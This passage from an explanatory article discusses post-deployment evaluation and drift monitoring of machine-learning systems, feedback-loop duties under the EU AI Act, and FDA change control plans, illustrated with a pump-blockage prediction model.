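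*AI as an intervention* similarly argues that hospitals should treat deploying an AI system as an intervention meant to improve outcomes. Evaluations after deployment still seem uncommon. Only 2 of the 20 studies in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, examined how a tool worked in practice after its initial introduction.

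Engineers often monitor drift instead, meaning changes in a model's inputs or predictions. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that drift stands in for performance because true labels are often unavailable while a system is running. Drift is a useful early warning, but a rainy month can change every flow reading without making the model less accurate. The model could also miss a rare new fault without any visible change in the monthly averages.

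### What regulators require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. These duties start on the same delayed dates as Article 14's oversight duties.

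Copied answers fit this description well, because a false alert becomes a label that makes further false alerts more likely. The fit is weaker for prevented failures, where the outputs that cause the problem are correct. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it by hand twice a year. A careful provider would guard against both problems whether or not the description covers them.

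Regulators also have to decide which updates need a new approval. Under the AI Act, changes to a learning system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them at the first conformity assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

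Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned that an earlier US proposal to let developers update models without requesting approval could allow bias from retraining to go unnoticed. An approved plan prevents this only if its tests use reliable labels. If the plan accepts any new version that does better on recent failure records, it could approve a model that no longer flags preventable blockages. A safer plan would also test each version on blockages that technicians confirmed, including those that operators cleared before the pump could fail.
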